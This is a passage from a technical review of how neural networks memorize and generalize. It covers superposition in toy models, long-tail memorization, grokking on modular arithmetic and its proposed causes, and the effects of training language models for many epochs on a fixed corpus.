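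The polygon works because two examples rarely share an active feature. When the network processes one example, its neighbours on the polygon are also partly activated, and the constants b subtract just enough to push them below zero, where ReLU removes them. With more corners, neighbours are closer together, so the points have to lie further from the centre to stay distinguishable. For examples with no overlap, the distance must be about 1.2 with five examples and about 6.8 with thirty. Henighan and colleagues note that with unlimited numerical precision the network could store any number of non-overlapping examples this way, but in their runs the distances peaked at around thirty examples and then dropped.

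Between the two regimes the arrangement was messy, and the average test loss rose before it fell, even though there were no wrong labels. Henighan and colleagues attribute the rise to the compression, which makes perfect reconstruction impossible and so acts like noise.

Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the main findings. Jermyn's networks switched to storing features only at about 20,000 examples, and neither he nor the original team could explain the difference from the original result. Changing the weight decay did not move the switching point. At least in the smallest networks, the switch came when the training set was large enough to contain each feature about ten times. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, the network stored that example and four features, instead of five features.

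This last result shows on a small scale how storage and general rules can share one network. Whether large networks work the same way is an open question, and Henighan and colleagues call their account naive. Their experiment varied the amount of data and kept the number of training steps fixed, so it shows what long training on a small dataset leads to, but not how the solution changes during a run.

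### When storing a rare case helps

Memorization in the sense used so far does not help on new cases. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses a weaker definition, under which memorization might or might not help. A training method memorizes an example's label to the extent that including the example in the training set raises the chance that the model labels it correctly. If a network labels an image correctly 95% of the time when the image is in the training set and 15% of the time when it is not, the memorization score is 0.8.

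Feldman argues that a good learner has to memorize labels in this sense when its data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare. Photographs of birds include many species in many poses, and a training set of n images will contain only one image of some of them. If a kind makes up about 1/n of all images, learning from its single example improves accuracy on later images of that kind. If the kind is far rarer, memorizing the example helps very little. The learner can't tell from one example which case it is in, so if it doesn't memorize rare examples, it also loses the useful ones. In a worked case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of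 around 15%.

The same reasoning covers some mislabelled images. If an image is the only one of its kind and its label is probably right, the learner should store the label, even though it will sometimes store a wrong one. If the training set contains many similar images with correct labels, storing a wrong label for one of them is unnecessary and can do harm. The double-descent experiments put wrong labels on both common and rare images, so storing labels does much more harm there than in Feldman's model.

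Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, and scored how much each image was memorized by comparing the networks that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but removing useless images would not have lowered accuracy at all, and the memorized set included outliers and mislabelled images as well as rare ones.

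They also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorized training image substantially raised accuracy on one test image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. The pairs involved 2.9% of the test set. Memorization played a much smaller role on MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples.

Later work has mostly extended this theory. According to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a further proof that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must memorize examples that are the only ones of their kind. It also notes that memorization can be harmful when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble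 typical datasets.

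## Modular addition and late generalization (grokking)

The image classifiers in the last section learned general patterns first and stored exceptions later, but on some small arithmetic tasks the order is reversed. A network stores its training examples within a few thousand steps, gets most other cases wrong for a long time, and then starts to answer them correctly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave this late generalization its name. Anyone who had stopped such a run at the usual point would have concluded that the network had only memorized its training examples.

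The standard task is modular addition. With a modulus of p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and sums that reach p start again from 0, like hours on a clock. When p is 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. The full table of sums has p² entries, or 9,409 when p is 97.

### Fitting early, generalizing late

Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, on a random part of such a table and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3. Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in a Sudoku. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the symbols).

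The best-known run by Power and colleagues used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Accuracy on the training equations was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely rose above chance until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to catch up. The held-out loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 and then fell, a very drawn-out case of double descent. The run used Adam with no weight decay, which they chose to show how late generalization can begin.

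Division is closely related to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and dividing two powers subtracts their exponents. Apart from the equations that involve 0, the division table modulo 97 is therefore the subtraction table modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, and a network that receives arbitrary symbols can't distinguish the two tables.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, with strong weight decay. In five runs with different random starts, the network fitted the training equations by step 2,000 to 4,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the held-out equations between steps 32,000 and 80,000. Generalizing took 9 to 38 times as long as fitting.

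The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. Power and colleagues measured this on another task, combining permutations of five objects. When the training set held about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. If that rate held over the whole range, a network trained on 25% of the table would need five to eight times as many steps as one trained on 30%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. When networks trained on more of the table, their training and held-out accuracy rose almost together.

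Within a range of training fractions, final accuracy was 100%, and training on less data only increased the time needed to reach it. In most learning problems, less data also makes the final model worse.

### The algorithm the network learns

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network computes once it has generalized. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, using the whole training set at every step. The network fitted the training set quickly but took around 10,000 steps to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the held-out equations.

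The network turns numbers into angles. It picks a whole number k, called a frequency, and represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p. For k = 1 this is the position of a clock hand after a of the p hours. It does the same for b. The middle layers then combine the two positions using the standard identities, where w stands for 2πk/p:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

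sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The result is the position of the hand after a + b hours. A full turn brings the hand back to where it was, so the wrap-around needs no separate step. Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc).

The score equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c.

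With p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, one hour is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. The cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and the sines are 0.434 and −0.975. The first identity gives 0.201 + 0.423, or about 0.62, and the second gives −0.097 + 0.878, or about 0.78. Those are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The table gives the scores of all seven answers for this frequency and the two others possible on a seven-hour clock.

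| Frequency | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Any one frequency picks the right answer, but adding several widens the gap between it and the wrong ones. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

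The evidence for this account is unusually good because Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network as well as observing it. Removing the five frequencies from the network's computations reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing the scores with that sum lowered the loss on held-out equations from 2.4 × 10^(−7) to 4.7 × 10^(−8).

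The data do not determine which frequencies a network ends up with. Manir and Rupa examined one transformer and two MLPs (plain networks of fully connected layers) after each had generalized on addition modulo 97. All three stored the numbers mainly as waves, but the transformer shared only one of its five strongest frequencies with one MLP and none with the other. The top five frequencies held 98.5% of the strength of the embeddings in the transformer and about 75% in the MLPs. The trained networks therefore differ internally, although they give almost the same answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes a more general algorithm for tables of this kind (called groups in mathematics) and finds that the clock method is that algorithm applied to modular addition.

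### What happens during the plateau

The network keeps changing while held-out accuracy stays flat. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to track two quantities through training. The *restricted loss* is the loss with every frequency except the five key ones removed, and it measures how well the general algorithm works by itself. The *excluded loss* is the loss with only the key frequencies removed. Both changed steadily well before held-out accuracy jumped.

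They divide the run into three phases. During memorization, the network fits the training equations without using the algorithm. During circuit formation, it gradually builds the algorithm, with little visible improvement on new equations. During cleanup, weight decay removes the stored answers and held-out accuracy jumps.

*A Toy Model of Universality* explains why the jump in accuracy looks sudden. On equations outside the training set, the memorized answers add noise that hides the general algorithm's effect until the algorithm becomes strong enough. Accuracy only records which answer has the highest score, so it can stay near chance while the right answer's score climbs, then rise sharply once that score passes the others. A flat accuracy curve is poor evidence that a run has settled.

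### Why the rule comes late

Researchers disagree about what drives the slow part of training. Weight decay is the most common explanation, and there is now a proof for a simple case. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) studies ridge regression, a linear model trained with weight decay, with more parameters than training examples. It proves that gradient descent fits the training data early, predicts badly on new data for a long time, and eventually predicts well. With a sufficiently large training set, the delay before it predicts well can be arbitrarily long if the weight decay is small enough.

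A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose the right answer is always 0, the only training input is (1,0), and both weights start at 1. With a step size of 0.1, each step shrinks the first weight by about a tenth, and the training error falls ten-thousandfold in 44 steps. The second weight doesn't affect the output on the training input, so only weight decay changes it. With λ = 0.001, it shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step and takes about 23,000 steps to fall to 0.1. Until then, the model gives wrong answers to any new input whose second feature isn't zero. Halving λ doubles the number of steps. With λ = 0 the second weight never changes, much like the linear classifier with squared loss that started at a perfect fit and stayed there.

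In this example, weight decay would make predictions worse if the right answer did depend on the second feature, because it would shrink that feature's weight. Power and colleagues suggest that weights close to zero suit small algorithmic tasks, and that this explains part, but not all, of the benefit of weight decay.

Varma and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to neural networks. A network can get the training equations right with a circuit (a part of the network that carries out one computation) that stores the answers or with one that computes them. The storing circuit needs larger weights with every extra example, while the computing circuit needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. Above some critical dataset size, the computing circuit reaches the same training loss with smaller weights, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

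This account predicts that a network that has already generalized should lose the rule if it trains further on a dataset below the critical size, where storing the answers takes smaller weights than the rule does. Varma and colleagues reported this loss and called it *ungrokking*, according to *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025). The loss is better evidence for the account than the delay in generalization, because a network that has learned the rule already fits the smaller dataset without memorizing it. It would also mean that the limit of training with weight decay depends on the current dataset, not on whether the network once had the rule.

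Measurements of the weights mostly support this explanation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) tracked the weights in 20 runs, 14 of which had a clear delay between fitting the training set and generalizing. In all 14, the weight vector was shorter when the network generalized than when it had fitted the training set, with a median ratio of 0.42. Manir and Rupa compared two MLPs with different activation functions and weight decay strengths. One generalized 26,000 steps after fitting and the other 180,000 steps after, but their weights had shrunk to almost the same size when they generalized. Manir and Rupa conclude that generalization becomes possible below a certain weight size. Their five networks of equal width, each run once, generalized at sizes between 0.016 and 0.025, so the threshold is approximate at best.

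Other researchers, including Kumar and colleagues, emphasize a shift from lazy to rich learning. In the lazy regime, the network's weights change little relative to their initial size, so it behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. It can fit the training set even if those features don't suit the task. Later, in the rich regime, the weights move enough to change the features, and the network then generalizes.

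Lyu and colleagues (2024) gave this idea a theoretical basis by analysing the early and late implicit biases of training. They proved that homogeneous networks with large initial weights and weight decay switch sharply from a lazy solution to a rich one. The result needs both conditions, so it overlaps with the explanation based on more efficient circuits. Xu and colleagues point out that the proof guarantees only that training approaches a KKT point, which need not be the best solution, so it does not establish that the network generalizes. Mohamadi and colleagues analyse modular addition itself, but they don't prove that gradient descent reaches the solution that generalizes.

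Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because some networks grok without it. Power and colleagues' most famous run had none. Xu and colleagues cite work by Gromov in which two-layer networks grokked modular arithmetic without regularization. Nanda and colleagues, however, found that their transformers never grokked without it. Their main runs lasted 40,000 steps, and the run by Power and colleagues barely generalized before 100,000, so some of these transformers may just not have trained for long enough.

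Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose that rounding errors explain why grokking often fails to appear without regularization. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^score for each answer by the sum of e^score over all answers. If there are two answers and the right one's score is higher by 17, the loss is log(1 + e^(−17)), or about 4 × 10^(−8). In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, 1 + 4 × 10^(−8) rounds to exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, as is the part of the gradient that would raise the right answer's score.

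Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The theorems about linear classifiers assume exact arithmetic, in which the gradient keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In a real computer, the weights can grow until part of the gradient is lost to rounding. On this view, weight decay helps partly because it stops the scores from growing so large.

Delays can also arise without weight decay or a deep network. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, analysed a linear classifier with scores w·x + b on separable data whose best boundary passes through the origin. During training, b settles at a constant that depends on the support vectors of the two classes, while the length of w grows like log t. The distance from the boundary to the origin is |b| divided by the length of w, so halving it requires roughly squaring the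 number of training steps. New points between the boundary and the origin stay misclassified until the boundary moves past them. A deep network trained on MNIST followed the same pattern.

These explanations probably apply to different cases. In all of them, the network fits the training set quickly, while a much slower process determines which of the many possible fits it ends up with. That process may be weight decay, a change of features, or the logarithmic growth of the weights.

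### How long the wait is

Several papers from 2026 measure the delay, and they only partly agree. Kataria trained MLPs with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, in 384 combinations of task, width, training fraction, step size and weight decay. The number of steps before held-out accuracy passed 95% roughly followed

T ∝ D^(−2.04) · λ^(−0.64) · η^(−0.50) · H^(−0.27),

where D is the fraction of the table used for training, λ the weight decay, η the step size and H the width. Doubling the training fraction made generalization about four times faster. Doubling the weight decay made it about 1.6 times faster, and doubling the width only 1.2 times.

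The formula accounts for 73% of the variation (R² = 0.73), or 82% when Kataria also allowed the factors to interact. Kataria fitted it only to the 297 runs that generalized. Another 59 had not generalized by step 150,000, and 28 diverged. Slow runs are more common with little weight decay, so leaving out the slowest ones probably makes weight decay look less important than it is. The exponent for width was estimated from only three widths.

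Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a different formula for the delay from theory. With step size η and weight decay λ, each step of weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, so shrinking them by a given factor takes time proportional to 1/(ηλ). The delay should therefore also be proportional to 1/(ηλ), and should grow with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared lengths of the weights before and after they shrink. The formula fitted 293 runs well, with an R² of 0.97 for weight decay. Tasks in which the weights did not shrink had no delay, as predicted.

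Weight decay alone would produce much too short a delay in at least one case. Manir and Rupa's transformer with λ = 1 started with a typical weight size of 0.126 and generalized at 0.025. With a step size of 0.001, weight decay alone would shrink the weights that much in about 1,600 steps, but the measured delay was 58,000 steps. For most of the delay, the training loss must have kept the weights large because the memorized answers depended on them. Truong and colleagues' formula has an unspecified constant that can account for the difference, but the formula can't predict the delay in a new run unless someone has measured the constant on a similar run.

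The two formulas imply different exponents for weight decay, −1 and −0.64. In Manir and Rupa's experiments, raising the weight decay tenfold cut the average delay of an MLP from 220,000 steps to about 25,000, close to inverse proportion. For a transformer, raising it fiftyfold cut the average delay only from about 203,000 steps to 24,000, and the delay sometimes rose between intermediate settings. Each average comes from three runs, which differed widely.

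Model size affects whether generalization is delayed. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for various primes. Very small networks learned neither the training equations nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized as soon as they fitted the training set, and only the largest showed a consistent delay.

Song and Ye found that the delay depends on whether a network memorizes faster than it learns the rule, rather than on whether it is large enough to memorize the table. They estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorizing half the table for p = 113 takes about 55,000 parameters. Some networks above the size needed for memorization still generalized without a delay. Song and Ye also measured how long each network took to learn the rule and how long it took to fit a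 random-label dataset with the same information content. Larger networks memorized much faster than small ones, but their time to learn the rule fell less steeply. The delay began at about the size where memorizing became faster than learning the rule, though not exactly there.

By the same reasoning, grokking should disappear for large primes, because the table grows with p² and takes longer to memorize. Song and Ye extrapolated from their fitted curves that no network would show a consistent delay for primes above about 168, whatever its size. At p = 197 and p = 199, none of the sizes they tried had a delay in all ten runs. In most of these experiments, the absence of grokking is a good outcome, because the network learns the rule without memorizing first.

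More data doesn't always speed up learning either. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports on small transformers trained to fill in the score matrix that a standard algorithm uses to align two DNA sequences. The networks reached high accuracy on new pairs in the fewest steps with a medium-sized training set, and larger sets slowed them down. Three-digit multiplication showed no such slowdown. To study the cause, So and colleagues added to each target four random bits, which a network could only memorize. With more data, the networks fitted the matrices before the random bits, so learning the rule evidently helped them fit the training set. Memorizing the bits took longer as the set grew.

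They also found that accidental patterns in small samples, such as one input bit that happens to predict the output, can help a network start learning the rule. Larger samples average these patterns out. This does not contradict the strong effect of training fraction that Kataria measured on tables of a single type with at least 30% of the entries available. But it means that an exponent from modular arithmetic may not hold for other tasks.

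### When generalization does not arrive

Networks trained on too little data can fail to generalize for as long as anyone has trained them. For each of their tasks, Power and colleagues found a minimum fraction of the data that the network had to train on to generalize within the step limit, and more complicated operations required a larger fraction. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even 95% was not enough, and the networks memorized the training set without finding a pattern.

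Too little weight decay has a similar effect. Manir and Rupa's transformer did not generalize in any of three runs of 400,000 steps with λ = 0.01, but generalized in all three with λ = 0.1. Their MLP, trained with a different optimizer, did not generalize in any run at λ = 0.00001 but generalized in every run between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.002 it did not fit even its training set within 60,000 steps.

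They describe the workable range of weight decay as narrow. That is true of their MLP, but their transformer generalized in every run with weight decay from 0.1 to 5.0, the largest value they tried. They also report that four-layer MLPs fail to grok. However, at the setting they used, the networks never fitted the training set, and wider four-layer MLPs with less weight decay generalized in all five runs. Excessive weight decay is a likelier cause of the failure than depth.

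Training for longer may fix a failure caused by too little weight decay, but not one caused by too much, because then the weights that minimize the total loss do not fit the training data. Kataria proposes that below a weight decay of about 1 the memorized solution is stable, so that no amount of training would lead to the rule. But many of Kataria's own networks, though fewer than 60%, did generalize at λ = 0.1, and the rest were trained for only 150,000 steps. Of Manir and Rupa's five two-layer MLPs, three generalized between steps 22,000 and 34,000, one generalized at step 212,000, which is past Kataria's limit, and one had not generalized by step 400,000.

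### Losing the rule again

A network that has generalized might later stop generalizing. Prakash and Martin trained a small ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images for ten million steps, far longer than most such experiments. Training accuracy was close to perfect between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and test accuracy peaked around step one million. Test accuracy then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking. Unlike ungrokking, it happened on the original training set and without weight decay.

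When they added weight decay, test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then levelled off. Modular addition with weight decay also looks stable over the training lengths tested so far. One of Manir and Rupa's MLPs passed 99% accuracy on held-out equations at step 33,000 and was at 99.35% at step 400,000. Weight decay gives the loss a minimum at finite weights, so the weights can converge. Without it, the weights in Prakash and Martin's network were still growing when the run ended.

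The weights of the linear classifier without weight decay also grow forever, but their direction converges, after which the classifier's answers hardly change. Prakash and Martin's network has nothing comparable to keep its answers stable, though they have not shown why it fails. Their main indicator, α, describes how the largest eigenvalues of a layer's weight matrix are spread out. In their theory, α is above 5 for nearly random weights and about 2 for a well-trained layer, and lower values indicate overfitting. The average α was 4.0 before generalization, 2.9 at the peak of test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse.

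They also shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and looked for unusually large eigenvalues, or outliers. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the matrix, so an outlier that remains comes from the values of the weights, not their arrangement. Such outliers appeared just before the collapse. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports the same kind of late collapse but ranks the outliers as the stronger signal and α as a secondary one.

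Both signals accompany the collapse, but that doesn't show that either causes it. The collapse occurred in small networks, and part of it might come from rounding errors, which do damage when weights are very large. The collapse is still clear evidence that a network can lose a general solution with further training on the same data.

### Beyond small algorithmic tasks

Most of this evidence comes from tables with a few thousand entries and an exact rule. *Omnigrok* (2022) found late generalization on MNIST images, film reviews and the properties of molecules, but the effect was weaker than on arithmetic and the training set-up was slightly non-standard. It explains this by proposing that memorized solutions occur at large weight sizes and general ones at smaller sizes, and that the difference between the two is less marked on real data. Xu and colleagues list further reports of grokking,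 in tasks such as finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and in large language models, but such reports are weak evidence of how common or how large the effect is.

Several findings suggest that long delays before generalization are unusual. Power and colleagues saw them only when the training set was close to the smallest size that allowed generalization. Song and Ye found that they disappear for small networks and for large tables. Xu and colleagues prove that tuning can remove the delay entirely, and they describe grokking as a consequence of particular training conditions. They cite an argument by Jeffares and van der Schaar that such conditions rarely arise in practice.

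Real datasets also differ from arithmetic tables because no single short rule covers every example. The image classifiers with noisy labels recovered some accuracy late in training, but they had already learned much of the pattern before they fitted the noise. Language models can also keep improving on new problems after their training accuracy levels off, though this may have a different cause. A later section describes an example from training on one maths problem.

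Late generalization is well established for small algorithmic tasks, and researchers know in detail what networks trained on modular addition end up computing. For large models trained on ordinary data, the experiments support only the weaker claim that a perfect training score and a flat test curve do not prove that learning is over. They give no reason to expect that most networks that memorize their training data would find a general rule with enough training.

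## Language models trained for many passes over one corpus

Researchers reused small sets of images and equations to study memorization and late generalization, but developers of language models are starting to reuse their data out of necessity. During pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout a large body of text, the corpus. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows about 3% a year. If both rates held for five years, developers would have nearly 900 times as much computing power for each token of web text.

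Before 2024, most developers made only one pass over their corpus. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists newer models whose developers repeat selected text. Olmo 3's developers allowed four to seven passes over some sources, and Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

### A formula in which repetition never hurts

Researchers compare pretrained models mainly by their held-out loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 3.43 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens (e^3.43 ≈ 31).

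Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) did the best-known early study of repeated text. They found that about four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that further epochs brought less and less. They summarized this in a formula for the amount of fresh text that a repeated corpus is worth. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, write it as

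D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the number of different tokens in the corpus, R the number of epochs after the first, and R\* a fitted constant. If R\* were 15, four epochs would be worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and infinitely many epochs would be worth 16.

According to this formula, endless training on a fixed corpus has a harmless limit, equivalent to a single pass over a larger corpus. This result is built into the formula, in which D′ can never fall as R rises. Ni and colleagues call this a flaw, since in practice the loss does go back up. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged the problem and excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with one-epoch runs on the same text and found that about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with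 a higher loss.

### Two hundred million tokens and no limit on compute

Kim and colleagues fixed a corpus of 200 million tokens of web text and asked how good a model could get with unlimited computing power. With standard settings, a model with 300 million parameters improved at first, then got worse with more epochs. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though each trained for its own best number of epochs.

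Stronger weight decay made larger models worthwhile. Pretraining usually uses a weight decay of 0.1. The best settings were 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for 600 million and 1.4 billion. The best training length stayed short, at 16 epochs for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones, whereas in modular addition weight decay made very long training worthwhile.

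With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, approximately following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. According to this formula, the loss would approach 3.43 as the models grew further. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the formula has three fitted constants and the data cover only four model sizes, but repeating the analysis with three random seeds changed the predicted limit by at most 0.02.

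An ensemble, which averages the output scores of several separately trained models, did better than one large model. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, the predicted floor was 3.34, and three such models together beat 3.43. Training each member for more epochs and with less weight decay than is best for a single model lowered the floor to 3.27. Using more and larger members lowered it to 3.17, against 3.75 for the unregularized recipe. The standard recipe would need an estimated five times as much text to match 3.17.

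Ensembles help because separate runs on the same text make different errors. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, gave most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li in which any one of several features of the data is enough to make most predictions, and a single run tends to learn only some of these features. If that is right, what a model learns from a fixed corpus depends partly on randomness in its training run.

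A single model can also get below the floor of 3.43 on this corpus. Kim and colleagues generated new text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on the original and generated text. It reached a loss of 3.36. A model trained the same way, with the generated text coming from one earlier model of its own size, roughly matched 3.43. Neither run used new human text, so the difference came from the method.

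### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong put a price on repetition. They find how much fresh text, read once, would give the same loss as a repeated run, and define the value of a repeated token as

η = (fresh-text equivalent − U) / (D − U),

where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. Suppose a model reads a billion-token corpus four times and ends with the loss that 3.4 billion fresh tokens would have given. The three billion repeated tokens then did the work of 2.4 billion fresh ones, so η is 0.8.

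In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The value of further epochs depended on the total number of training tokens per parameter. With eight epochs and 5 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth nothing or did harm. With 300 training tokens per parameter, it was worth about 0.65 of a fresh token.

The critical epoch count, at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one, was about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. This gives about 5.5 epochs for 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and about 10.6 epochs for 300. At small budgets, the measured counts were slightly lower than the formula predicts, at four to five epochs. Because the value of one half is an average over all the repeats, a token repeated in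 the last epoch before the critical count is worth less than half a fresh one.

In a separate experiment, Chai and Xiong trained eight models on the same billion tokens. The five largest, with 127 million to 2 billion parameters, reached their lowest loss after 15.3, 7.9, 5.8, 4.1 and 3.6 epochs, in order of increasing model size. After 32 epochs, the models with 1 and 2 billion parameters had a higher loss than after one epoch. The loss of the three smallest models, with 14 to 59 million parameters, did not clearly rise within 64 epochs.

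The best epoch count fell for larger models because they had less text per parameter. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best count on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 epochs. Some of the disagreement in earlier work comes from whether the corpus grew with the model. Xue and colleagues, for example, kept the corpus fixed and found that repetition hurt larger models more.

For the cost of repetition, Chai and Xiong fitted the formula

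extra loss = 0.0203 × ((R − 1)·N/U)^1.07,

where R is now the total number of epochs and N counts all parameters. The extra loss is measured against fresh text at equal compute, in bits per byte of text. (One bit per byte is very roughly 3 on the per-token scale that Kim and colleagues use.) Four epochs over a corpus with 5 tokens per parameter cost about 0.01, which agrees with the finding that four epochs are nearly free. Sixteen epochs over a corpus with 1 token per parameter cost about 0.37.

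The order of the repeats also matters. Showing the model each part of the corpus several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly closed the gap between the loss on seen and unseen text, which people often use as a sign of overfitting, so a bad model can have a small gap. Computer code, which is more predictable than prose, could be repeated fewer times before the model got worse.

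These runs used neither weight decay nor dropout, so regularized training can probably use more epochs. Chai and Xiong summarize the best epoch count as 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51. This formula gives about 5 and 4 epochs for the two smaller models of Kim and colleagues, but both did best at 16. The two groups also used different optimizers and text, so regularization may not explain the whole difference.

### How far the best stopping point can move

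Two studies from 2026 tried to make more epochs useful by changing the training recipe. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) used a corpus of a billion tokens and varied the batch size. Public recipes for models of this size use batches of 512 to 2,048 sequences, but a batch of 64 gave a lower loss, probably because noisier updates make it harder to fit accidental details of the text. Min then also cut the documents into new sequences for every epoch and applied weight decay to a single set of embeddings shared between input and output.

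| Recipe | Best epoch count, 153 million parameters | Best epoch count, 1.5 billion parameters | Best loss, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 512 | 40 | 8 | 3.124 |
| Batches of 64 | 112 | 20 | 2.977 |
| Small batches, new sequences, embedding decay | 240 | 32 | 2.946 |

The best stopping point for the smaller model changed sixfold on the same text. Chai and Xiong's model of similar size, also trained on a billion tokens, did best at about 15 epochs. The best epoch count for one recipe is therefore a poor guide to the best count for another. The run in the last row also took many more epochs for a fairly small improvement in loss.

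Min's best recipe can take an impractical amount of time because its small batches require many sequential updates. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, Min extrapolated that the best stopping point would be about 214 epochs, which would take 6,144 processors 22.6 years. Min describes this estimate as illustrative, and the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters.

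Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, changed the text at each pass. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on only 75 million tokens. With ordinary training, its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose steadily until epoch 100. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones, while still training the model to predict the original text, lowered the minimum to 3.841 and moved it to epoch 28. The best combination, which also trained the model on reversed text and on predicting tokens further ahead, reached 3.805.

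All of these runs overfitted eventually, although the held-out loss of one that predicted up to five tokens ahead was still near its minimum at epoch 100. Each pass alters the examples, so the dataset is not strictly fixed. But the alterations add no new information about language, which may be why they delay overfitting without preventing it.

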